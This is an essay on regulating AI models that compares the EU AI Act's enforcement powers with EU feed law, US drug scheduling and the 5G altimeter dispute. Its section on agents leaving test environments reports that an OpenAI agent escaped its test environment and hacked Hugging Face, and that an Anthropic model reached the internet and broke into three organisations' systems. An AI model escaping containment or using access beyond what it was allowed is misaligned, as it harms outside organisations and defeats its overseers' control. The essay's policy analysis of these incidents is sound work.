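The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the members, at least 31, must support it. The panel's rulebook, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

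An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything beyond making that decision. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's preamble is stronger. *Recital 163*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital can't override an article, and the rulebook expressly allows the AI Office to close an alert without action. The rulebook doesn't require the office to explain why, although it does require reasons when the office turns down the panel's request for a developer's documents.

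Information requests are the easiest power for the Commission to use, because it doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. The panel can ask the Commission to send one if a third of the panel's members agree. But only the rapporteur (the member who leads the task) and two contributors may read the reply. If the panel then wanted to issue an alert based on that reply, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who hadn't seen it.

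The AI Office gets much better access in an evaluation than AISI gets by consent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code and the machines it runs on, and for everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. A developer who could watch the tests might learn the questions or quietly patch a flaw while evaluators were still measuring it. Before it begins an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

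The Commission can hand the work to outside experts, including members of the panel. It must check these experts' links to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent.

The Act doesn't require an evaluation before a model goes on sale. If the Commission later objects, a developer in Europe usually has no clearance to cite, but it also can't complain that the Commission has changed its mind.

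The Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 doesn't require one before it withdraws the model altogether. On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence for the harsher measure. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU measures must be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal if it lacked the evidence to demand even a better filter.

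Article 93 refers to "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. It can also accept a developer's promises, make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government at the end of June were similar but lacked the same legal basis.

The July 2026 rules also give the Commission an emergency power to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, so it couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had complied with every rule. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because it appears in the implementing rules and not in Articles 90 to 94 or 101. The Commission may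 use implementing rules to fill in a law's details but not to add to its essential content.

### The developer's rights

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) is a single sentence that borrows its protections from an older EU law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company must get at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission could therefore move as fast as Lutnick did against Fable 5, but it would have to give more detailed reasons.

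To impose a fine, the Commission must follow a longer procedure, which includes sending the developer its preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

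### When national authorities disagree about an AI system

The Act has a separate procedure for conflicts between national regulators. This procedure applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies sell, such as a recruitment tool that runs on a general-purpose model.

Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority evaluates a system it considers risky and can require the operator to fix or withdraw it. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system, and it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Article 80 lets an authority reclassify a system that its provider has wrongly treated as not high-risk.

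Authorities in other countries then have three months to object. If one of them does, or if the Commission thinks the restriction is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the national authority and the company and decides whether the restriction is justified. It has six months from the original notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it about three months. For practices that the Act bans outright, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide. If the Commission finds the restriction justified, every member state must restrict the system too. If it doesn't, the first country must lift its restriction.

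The American agencies had nothing comparable in June. The NSA and CAISI seemed to disagree about Fable 5's safeguards, and no one was required to resolve the disagreement by a deadline.

However, the European procedure doesn't cover the underlying models, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers over them. Suppose the French authority restricted a chatbot because it thought the model inside was dangerous, and the German authority objected. The Commission would have to decide whether France could restrict the chatbot. France could also ask the Commission to investigate the model, but that request would not trigger a six-month deadline for an answer.

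The procedure may also get little use at first. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. Early disputes will therefore probably be about banned practices or transparency.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first inquiries under its new powers are about accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. An Anthropic model got onto the internet during a test and broke into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

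OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The others were external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

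Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

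OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. Legal experts made this point in October. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial conducted outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended use, and nobody seems to have intended these break-ins.

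The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is the Commission's better argument. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model. The mention of development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest if the model was already on sale when the incident happened, since a test at that stage doesn't come before release, and weakest if the company never sold the model.

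Researchers have also complained about this uncertainty. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) analysed the Act's exceptions for scientific and product-oriented research and found that in many cases the Act doesn't account for how AI researchers work. A very wide exemption would let a developer run a dangerous unreleased model behind a weak barrier for months, while a very narrow one would discourage tests of whether a model tries to escape.

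The inquiries have so far relied on documents, and the reports don't mention any evaluation of a model by the AI Office. An evaluation might show how readily a model looks for a way out of a test environment, but not whether the company's precautions in July were reasonable given what its staff knew, which the Commission would have to establish before fining it for negligence.

### The ban on virginiamycin

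If the Commission restricts a model and the developer sues, the judges will examine how the Commission treated the expert evidence. The EU treaties require EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. A court case over animal feed established what that duty requires when an institution rejects its own scientists' opinion.

Farmers mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed to make animals grow faster. The constant low doses also favoured resistant bacteria in the animals' guts. Public health officials feared that these bacteria, or their resistance genes, would pass to people and make streptogramins, a related family of human antibiotics, less effective. Doctors wanted these drugs for infections that other antibiotics could no longer cure.

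Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998. It used a safeguard clause in EU feed law that, like Article 79, let one country act first and left the final decision to the EU. The Commission consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). In July, SCAN concluded that Denmark had produced no new evidence of streptogramin resistance passing from animal bacteria to those in the human gut, and that using virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December, the Council, in which national ministers sit, nevertheless withdrew the authorisations for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the EU. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, went to court.

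Pfizer lost its case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), in September 2002. The Court of First Instance held that SCAN's opinion did not bind the Council. It reasoned that a scientific committee has expertise but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that political institutions should decide how much risk the public accepts. But an institution that departs from an expert opinion must give specific reasons, and their scientific level must be "at least commensurate" with the opinion's.

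The Council met this standard without running its own study. It accepted parts of SCAN's analysis but disputed the conclusion. An experiment on live rats had shown resistance passing between gut bacteria, and the Council gave it more weight than SCAN had. It could also cite reports from the World Health Organization and several national bodies that had recommended phasing out growth promoters related to human medicines.

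The judges found that the Council had made no manifest error, without deciding whether SCAN or the Council had read the rat experiment correctly. The Council could take precautions before the danger was proved, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. This leaves an institution a lot of room, because any serious body of research contains some studies that point the other way, and a determined official can often find a respectable one to cite. The duty still rules out decisions that ignore the experts or answer them only with a general appeal to caution.

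On the same day, the court upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, in *Alpharma v Council* (T-70/99). The institutions had banned it without obtaining SCAN's opinion. The judges accepted this but warned that institutions facing complex scientific facts may skip the expert committee only in exceptional situations and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

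### What the Pfizer rule would ask of the Commission

No court has yet applied *Pfizer* to the AI Act, so its effect there can only be inferred. The closest parallel would be the Commission withdrawing a model after the panel had advised that the model's safeguards were adequate.

The Commission would probably have to answer the panel point by point. If the panel had found that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing beyond what weaker models offer, the Commission could cite tests on harder targets and explain why they were more informative. It would need more than a warning from a rival company's chief executive or an intelligence agency's bare conclusion that somebody could remove the filters.

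The Commission would have more freedom if it accepted the panel's findings but tolerated less risk. It might agree that a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and still consider 1% too high. That is a political judgement, which *Pfizer* leaves to the political institutions. But the Commission would have to make that judgement openly, and couldn't defend it by pretending that the panel had measured the risk wrongly.

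The Commission might also need to ask the panel for an opinion before withdrawing a model. Article 93 doesn't require this, and an alert isn't a full opinion on withdrawal. But *Alpharma* suggests that a withdrawal without any independent scientific advice would be vulnerable in court, unless the judges treated the AI Office's own evaluation as a sufficient guarantee of objectivity.

The *Pfizer* rule protects developers from an overcautious Commission far better than it protects the public when the panel is worried and the Commission isn't. If 40 members voted for an alert about a model and the AI Office closed the alert two weeks later, no developer would have suffered a loss, so none would sue. The panel probably couldn't sue either, and a member of the public would find it very hard to show that the Commission had a legal duty to act, because Article 90 provides only that it "may".

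Court review is also slow. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while its case continued, and the court's president refused in June 1999. The judgment came three years and nine months after the ban. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a developer that won after such a delay would regain the right to sell a model that few people still wanted. The duty to give reasons will have most of its effect before any court case, when officials draft a decision and realise that they can't write a convincing answer to the experts.

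### What joining the two functions solves

The AI Office can act on findings that worry it. Its staff don't have to persuade a separate regulator that the problem exists or find an agency with the right powers. They also don't depend on the developer's goodwill for access, although a developer under pressure from Washington might still refuse and risk a fine.

Responsibility is also clearer. When members of Congress asked Kessler about the assessment behind the June order, he could point to another part of the Commerce Department. The Commission couldn't do this because it is responsible for both the evaluation and the decision.

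But staff can still disagree when one institution does both jobs. An engineer in the AI Office may conclude that a model's safeguards are good while a commissioner wants to show that the new law will be enforced. Or the engineer may be alarmed by the model while colleagues responsible for trade worry about American retaliation. In the United States, some of this would appear as a dispute between agencies, which journalists and Congress could ask about. In Brussels it could be settled in a meeting, and the public might see only the final decision.

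The developer might not see much more. It gets every document that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, but it has no right to see internal documents of the Commission or the panel. If the AI Office's engineers wrote a memo opposing a withdrawal, the developer's lawyers might never learn of it. This secrecy also has a benefit, because engineers write more frankly when they don't expect a company's lawyers to quote them.

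The panel is meant to give an independent view, and in some ways it is better placed to do so than CAISI. Its members have other careers, can start an alert without permission and must stay free of ties to AI companies. But the Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms, chooses their chair on their recommendation, and decides what happens to their alerts. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat. Members can still disagree with the Commission, and a majority of 60 experts would be awkward to ignore if people knew how they had voted. The rules require the panel to publish its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but don't clearly require it to publish alerts.

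Developers may also be less candid with the AI Office than with AISI, because the people who hold its compliance dialogues can later recommend a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their escaped agents and now face possible investigations. Another developer might volunteer less, or might send a fuller account at the start, hoping to avoid a formal request.

The Commission could reduce these problems without splitting the AI Office. Its evaluators could record their technical findings before anyone drafts a decision, and the office could publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert. A developer or a member of the European Parliament could then compare what the evaluators found with what the Commission did.

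## Drug scheduling, where one agency's findings bind another

The EU's Council could overrule its scientists on virginiamycin because it gave good enough reasons. American drug law gives the enforcer less freedom. Before the Attorney General puts a drug under federal control, he must normally ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, and its findings on those matters bind him. If HHS recommends leaving the drug uncontrolled, he can't control it.

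These rules are in section 811(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, part of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I and the lightest in Schedule V. The Attorney General usually leaves scheduling decisions to the Justice Department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The Senate's version of the Act required the Attorney General only to seek HHS's "advice". Health officials, doctors and scientists objected that scheduling was largely a medical question and that the Justice Department had no medical expertise. The House then made the scientific part of HHS's advice binding. *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), a Department of Justice legal opinion, recounts this history.

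### Which findings bind the DEA

The Act lists eight factors to consider. Five are scientific: the drug's pharmacology, the state of knowledge about it, its risk to public health, how strongly it causes dependence, and whether it is a precursor of a controlled drug. The other three concern abuse, where police evidence matters as well as medical evidence, and HHS evaluates only their scientific side. The DEA had argued in 2021 that HHS's findings bound it only on the three abuse factors, but the Justice Department's lawyers held that HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA on all eight.

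The Attorney General draws the conclusions that decide a drug's schedule. To put a drug in Schedule I, he must find that it has a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. HHS has to recommend a schedule, but he may choose a different one. HHS can stop the DEA from controlling a drug but can't make the DEA control one. This imbalance is justified because scheduling a drug can make possessing it a crime.

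The Attorney General can also schedule a drug without HHS's evaluation in two cases. In an emergency, he can temporarily place a drug in Schedule I if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that approves medicines, has not approved it. The DEA used this power on MDMA. If a treaty requires control, he can choose the schedule without the usual findings. The Justice Department used this power on medical marijuana.

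### The marijuana dispute

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. From 1992, the DEA recognized a drug's medical use only if the FDA had approved the drug or it passed a five-part test. The test required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies proving that the drug worked, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available evidence. Marijuana did not meet this standard, and the DEA rejected petitions to reschedule it in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

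In October 2022 President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's scheduling. HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023, using a new test it had devised. It considered whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug under state programmes, and whether there was "some credible scientific support" for at least one of its medical uses. HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana to over six million registered patients. It found some support for treating pain, anorexia, and nausea and vomiting, although no professional medical organisation recommended the drug and one advised against it.

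The two tests led to opposite conclusions mainly because they required different amounts of evidence. The DEA wanted the kind of trials that the FDA requires for a new medicine. HHS accepted weaker studies because so many practitioners already had experience with the drug. Pharmacologists can report the quality of the studies, but they have no special authority on what standard the studies should meet.

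The DEA also objected that state legislatures, whose programmes HHS was counting, are less rigorous than federal agencies. HHS thought its findings bound the DEA until the final decision, but the DEA thought they were binding only at the beginning.

The Attorney General asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes within the executive branch, to answer these questions. Its April 2024 opinion found that the DEA's test was too narrow and that passing HHS's test was enough. The office also held that HHS's underlying findings, such as whether credible scientific support exists, bound the DEA, but that HHS's overall conclusion on medical use did not, because deciding whether a certain amount of use counts as "accepted" is closer to applying a legal standard than to doing science.

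HHS's findings bound the DEA only until it formally proposed a rule. After that, anyone taking part in the hearing can submit contrary evidence, and the DEA must decide on the whole record, which it couldn't do if the findings were still fixed. The office added that the DEA must still give those findings "significant deference" and may not redo the evaluation from scratch. It called the question close, and its answer is a sensible compromise, though it leaves unclear how much new evidence would outweigh the deference.

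The DEA showed its reluctance in the proposed rule of May 2024, which noted that the agency had not yet decided on the right schedule. The Attorney General signed the rule instead of the DEA's administrator. An enforcer that can't reject a finding can still ask for more evidence, and the DEA identified ten categories of information in the proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for that information in a letter, and asked why the administrator hadn't signed the rule.

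A hearing was due to begin in January 2025. Supporters of the change asked the judge to remove the DEA as the proposal's official advocate, because they believed it was working against the proposal. He refused but paused the case so they could appeal, and the pause lasted a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026).

President Trump, who complained that officials were "slow-walking" marijuana's rescheduling (FDA Law Blog, 2026), ordered the Attorney General on December 18, 2025, to speed it up. On April 23, 2026, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used the treaty power to move state-licensed medical marijuana, and any marijuana products the FDA approves, to Schedule III. The treaty power let him ignore HHS, but he wrote that he had chosen the option that "most closely aligns to HHS's findings" (Congressional Research Service,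 *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026). Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana challenged the order in a *Petition for Review* (2026). In November the DEA issued its first registrations under the order, to more than 900 dispensaries.

All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I while a new hearing, set to open on June 29, considered the broader proposal. By then the DEA had changed sides, and its lawyers argued in the *Government's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) that marijuana no longer met two of the three requirements for Schedule I. The opponents relied heavily on the DEA's own pharmacologist, citing her 25 times in their brief, while the DEA's brief cited her once, according to Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026).

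In late September the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case over a report on drug scheduling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reported that he declined in October to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reported that the parties had filed their final briefs by November 6. Julius does not appear to have issued his recommendation since, and the DEA may reject it when he does.

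### MDMA and the missing approval

The DEA rejected such a recommendation in the 1980s, in a case about MDMA, the drug also sold as ecstasy, which some psychiatrists were using in therapy. The DEA put MDMA in Schedule I temporarily in 1985 and wanted to keep it there, and HHS agreed. Francis Young, the DEA's administrative law judge, recommended Schedule III in 1986. The DEA's administrator overruled him, reasoning that a drug without FDA approval could not have an accepted medical use.

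Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, took the DEA to court and won. In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), a federal appeals court in Boston held that "absolute reliance on the absence of FDA approval" was contrary to Congress's intent. The phrase "medical use" doesn't appear in the law on FDA approval. The FDA can reject a drug because the application lacks patent information or the factory's methods are inadequate, and it won't approve a drug unless a company applies. Congress wrote FDA approval into the Act where it wanted that approval to matter in drug scheduling, as in the emergency power.

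The court sided with Grinspoon only in part, rejecting his argument that the views of certain members of the medical community should decide what counts as accepted medical use. The DEA reconsidered and put MDMA back in Schedule I in February 1988. Four years later it modelled its five-part test on the FDA's core standards, so a drug without FDA approval still needed much the same evidence as an approved one.

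The reasoning is useful beyond drugs, because enforcers can easily mistake a missing approval for a bad result. If a developer never gives CAISI its model, CAISI has made no finding about the model's safeguards. BIS might reasonably be more suspicious of a developer that refuses testing, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as a failed test.

### Thresholds, old findings and political pressure

Under Section 811(b), HHS establishes what a drug does and the DEA decides what to do about it. The marijuana dispute shows how hard it is to separate the facts from the decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold for "accepted" and for "high potential for abuse", even though both terms sound like factual findings. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) reports that the GAO found the FDA had never defined "potential for abuse" in the Act's 56 years. The Drug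 Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) adds that the FDA told the auditors its two-part test was never meant to be the standard. If so, it is uncertain which test will apply to the next drug.

The separation still does some good. Before it proposed the rule, the DEA could not deny that there was credible evidence for treating pain with marijuana, so it had to argue that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The Office of Legal Counsel could judge that argument without medical training.

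Findings also go out of date. HHS's evaluation of marijuana is more than three years old, and opponents can fairly ask whether newer studies would change it. The Office of Legal Counsel's compromise handles this reasonably well for marijuana, but a model's safeguards can change much faster, as Fable 5's did within about three weeks of its release.

Politicians also have a reason to pressure a tester whose findings bind another agency. In 2016, HHS supported keeping marijuana in Schedule I, and it adopted its new test only after President Biden asked for a review. It had a legitimate reason to change its position, because medical use had spread and doctors had more experience. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Biden's request influenced the change.

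Testers with only an advisory role also face this pressure. CAISI's findings aren't binding, yet the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models. Enforcers face pressure too. The DEA, which had doubted the case for Schedule III under Biden, argued for it after Trump's order.

Marks (2025) argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* that the division of powers has already collapsed, with law enforcement officials taking over powers meant for health experts. The GAO's figures, reported by Hasse (2026) in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, look more reassuring, since the DEA sided with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. But the agencies would also agree every time if HHS routinely deferred to the DEA, which would support Marks. The count also leaves out cases that never reached a decision, and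 a reluctant enforcer can add to those by waiting.

### A binding finding about safeguards

A law modelled on section 811(b) could require BIS to ask CAISI for findings, and to accept them, before restricting a model over a jailbreak. The table shows one way to divide the questions between the two agencies.

| Question | Who would settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique work on the released version, and how often? | CAISI | Its staff can repeat the attack and count |
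| How much can the model then do that other available models can't? | CAISI | It can give them all the same hard tasks |
| How long did testers with a stated level of access need to find a way in? | CAISI | This is a record of what happened, though a better team might be faster |
| Are the safeguards "strong" or "adequate"? | BIS | The answer depends on how much risk is acceptable |
| Who is likely to use the technique? | BIS | The answer may depend on intelligence that CAISI hasn't seen |
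| Should the developer patch the model, limit access or withdraw it? | BIS | Somebody has to weigh the harm against what users would lose |

CAISI's reported view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" would not bind BIS under this division, because the phrase, like "accepted medical use", depends on a standard that somebody had to choose. CAISI would have to report the attempts, hours and success rates behind that view.

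A binding number should come with its uncertainty. Suppose CAISI ran the Firefox test 250 times on each model, and Fable 5, with Amazon's rewording, succeeded 30 times while Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times. (These figures are made up.) The rates are 12% and 8.8%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, but with so few trials the true difference could plausibly be from zero to almost 9 points. BIS would have to accept that range. It could still prepare for the largest difference in the range, or decide that even 3 points was too much for a model on public sale. But it could not claim that the rewording released the full abilities of Mythos 5, which succeeded 88.4% of the time.

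The law would need deadlines. Section 811(b) requires HHS to report only "within a reasonable time", and HHS took almost eleven months over marijuana. BIS could have an emergency power like the one the DEA used on MDMA, perhaps letting it restrict a model for ten days while CAISI tested the jailbreak. The restriction should lapse unless BIS could justify it with CAISI's findings or separate evidence of its own. Otherwise BIS could keep a model offline by giving CAISI too little information to reach a finding. Each finding should also specify the versions of the model and filters that CAISI tested, and should stop being binding when either changes substantially.

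HHS's veto is a poor fit for AI models. The DEA has little reason to act against a drug that HHS considers harmless, but a model with excellent safeguards can still be dangerous if a foreign intelligence service is about to steal its weights. CAISI's finding should keep BIS from exaggerating a jailbreak while leaving it free to act on other dangers.

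## The dispute over 5G and aircraft altimeters

In 1970 Congress decided whose scientific findings count when two agencies disagree about a drug, but it made no such rule for radio signals that might disturb aircraft. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates private use of the airwaves, found that new 5G mobile networks would not harm aircraft instruments. In December 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, restricted flights because it thought the networks might harm those instruments. By then mobile companies had bid about $81 billion for the frequencies.

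### How a 5G tower can disturb an altimeter

A radio altimeter sends a signal to the ground and times the echo to measure the aircraft's height. It transmits at only about one watt, so its receiver has to be very sensitive, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *RTCA Sees ‘Widespread’ Risks to Aviation in Plan for Shared Radio Frequency*. No other sensor on a civil aircraft measures height above the ground directly. The FAA explains in *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) that automatic landing systems use the reading to determine when to raise the nose and reduce power before touchdown. A wrong reading could make the aircraft manoeuvre unexpectedly near the ground, and the pilot might not notice in time.

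Altimeters use the frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz worldwide. The neighbouring frequencies used to carry mainly satellite signals, which are weak. In March 2020 the FCC opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to mobile networks, which transmit at much higher power. The FCC left a gap of 220 MHz below the altimeter band, double the minimum that Boeing had discussed in its first comments.

A 5G tower can still interfere with an altimeter across that gap in two ways. Some of the tower's energy may spill into the altimeter's own frequencies, which the mobile company has to fix. The altimeter's filter may also let in too much of the tower's main signal, which then drowns out the echo, and a better filter would fix that. Each industry could therefore reasonably say that the other's equipment needed work.

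### What each side tested

The aviation industry gave the FCC preliminary results before the decision. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an aviation research group, had simulated 5G signals and recorded the power at which altimeters began to misread their height. Its worst case was an aircraft at 200 feet with many other altimeters transmitting nearby. In that case, errors began at between −51 and −21 dBm/MHz, depending on the type of altimeter. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so the least sensitive type tolerated a thousand times as much power as the most sensitive. A signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, so a tower that disturbed the least sensitive type at 50 metres would disturb the most sensitive at about 1.6 kilometres.

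T-Mobile paid the engineering firm Alion to review this work. Alion objected that AVSI had measured how much interference altimeters could tolerate without checking whether a real network would produce that much. It also thought the simulated signal spilled more energy into neighbouring frequencies than FCC rules allow from virtually any base station. AVSI (2021) acknowledged that it had not tested a comprehensive set of altimeters or studied how aircraft and base stations would interact in practice.

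In its 2020 order, the FCC sided with T-Mobile and Alion. It concluded that AVSI had not shown that harmful interference was likely "under reasonable scenarios", and that the gap and its limits on power were sufficient. This was a fair reading of AVSI's results, but the FCC put the burden of proof on aviation and cited no test of its own showing that the altimeters would work. It encouraged further study and left any remaining danger to the aviation industry, which it expected to take "appropriate action, if necessary".

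RTCA, which develops aviation standards and advises the FAA, published a fuller study in October 2020. RTCA tested nine altimeter models from five manufacturers, according to Remcom's *Assessing 5G Radar Altimeter Interference for Realistic Instrument Landing System Approaches*. It assumed the worst reflection from the ground and allowed for a steep bank, which weakens the altimeter's reception. It found a "major risk" of harmful interference, including "the possibility of catastrophic failures leading to multiple fatalities" if nobody took precautions, and said the aviation industry could not reduce the risk enough by itself.

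The wireless industry attacked the study. *Mid-Band Spectrum and the Co-Existence with Radio Altimeters* (2021), by the trade group 5G Americas, lists what the group considers technical flaws and points to networks abroad that had caused no interference. NBAA (2021), the business aviation association, joined others in replying to similar criticism from CTIA, the main American wireless association. They said CTIA misunderstood how aviation analyses safety and should have participated fully in the study.

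The two industries were largely answering different questions. RTCA's *Potential 5G Interference to Radar Altimeters Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) summarised the organisation's conclusion as interference being "possible", whereas the FCC had asked whether it was likely. Both can be right, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the worst ground reflection occurs on 1 landing in 10, an unfavourable bank on 1 in 50 and the weakest type of altimeter on 1 in 20, all independently. They coincide on 1 landing in 10,000, which an FCC engineer could fairly call unlikely. But with 10 million landings a year, they coincide about 1,000 times. Most of those pilots would be able to see the runway, but an FAA official has to worry about the ones in fog. Aircraft designers conventionally have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is a far stricter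 standard than "unlikely".

The two sides were also considering different altimeters. The FCC reasoned that well-designed equipment should not receive significant interference across such a wide frequency gap, while RTCA was concerned with the equipment airlines were using. The FCC had a good argument about how manufacturers should build altimeters, but RTCA's approach was the better guide to what would happen when the networks went live, because aircraft would still be carrying the old altimeters.

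### Experience abroad

A paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, describes an Australian study that used the type of altimeter most easily overloaded by outside signals. The Australian regulator found that the result depended heavily on the assumed filter. The regulator suggested that the usual assumptions were too conservative, because nobody had reported interference.

That record is some evidence of safety, since a danger as widespread as RTCA described should have produced some reports. But foreign networks did not always match the American plan. According to *ECC Report 362* (2024), a study by CEPT, the body of European postal and telecommunications regulators, public 5G networks in Europe use 3.4 to 3.8 GHz. That leaves a gap of 400 MHz below the altimeter band, compared with 220 MHz in the American plan. Only local networks with low or medium power come closer.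 *ECC Report 362* also found that altimeter models differ by several orders of magnitude in how much interference they tolerate, so a country could go years without trouble because the least tolerant models seldom passed the strongest towers. And a pilot who sees one odd reading on a clear day may not report it.

### From the auction to the flight restrictions

The aviation industry had been raising the problem with the FCC since 2017, according to a coalition letter published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2020). In May 2020 the Aerospace Industries Association petitioned the FCC to reconsider its order and add technical limits. On December 7, once they had RTCA's results, aviation groups asked for specific limits on 5G. Bidding began the next day as scheduled.

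A year later the FAA issued directives prohibiting aeroplanes and helicopters from certain landings and other operations that depend on the altimeter, wherever official notices warned of 5G signals. In the helicopter directive (Federal Register, 2021), the FAA relied on RTCA's finding of a major risk. FAA staff had belonged to the task force that produced this finding, so it was less independent of the enforcer than it might look.

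The FAA has no authority over phone towers, so it restricted aircraft. The mobile companies could still legally switch on their networks, but airlines would then have had to cancel or divert flights in bad weather. Verizon and AT&T had planned to start in early December 2021 but postponed to January 5 and then to January 19, 2022. They also agreed to delay switching on towers near airports.

The FAA then cleared altimeters model by model, and by the end of January about 90% of the American airline fleet could make most low-visibility landings again. Much of the danger evidently depended on details the two industries could have exchanged in 2020, such as where the towers stood, how strongly they transmitted and which altimeter an aircraft carried.

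The FAA counts more than a year of delay before mobile companies could use full power near airports. Airways reported that by July 2023 all 21 licence holders had promised to transmit at less than the power they had bought the right to use until January 2028, and that airlines finished a first round of altimeter refits that September.

A member of the public told the FAA in 2026 that no systematic interference had occurred. This doesn't show that the FCC was right in 2020, because the companies had limited their signals and the airlines had improved their altimeters. The FAA still says that today's altimeters could not withstand signals at the full strength the FCC originally allowed.

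### Why the agencies did not settle it before the auction

The FCC manages private use of the American airwaves, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages federal use. NTIA chairs a committee of 19 federal bodies that use radio, including the FAA, and the FCC attends as a liaison, according to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024). The FAA's official objections were therefore supposed to reach the FCC through NTIA.

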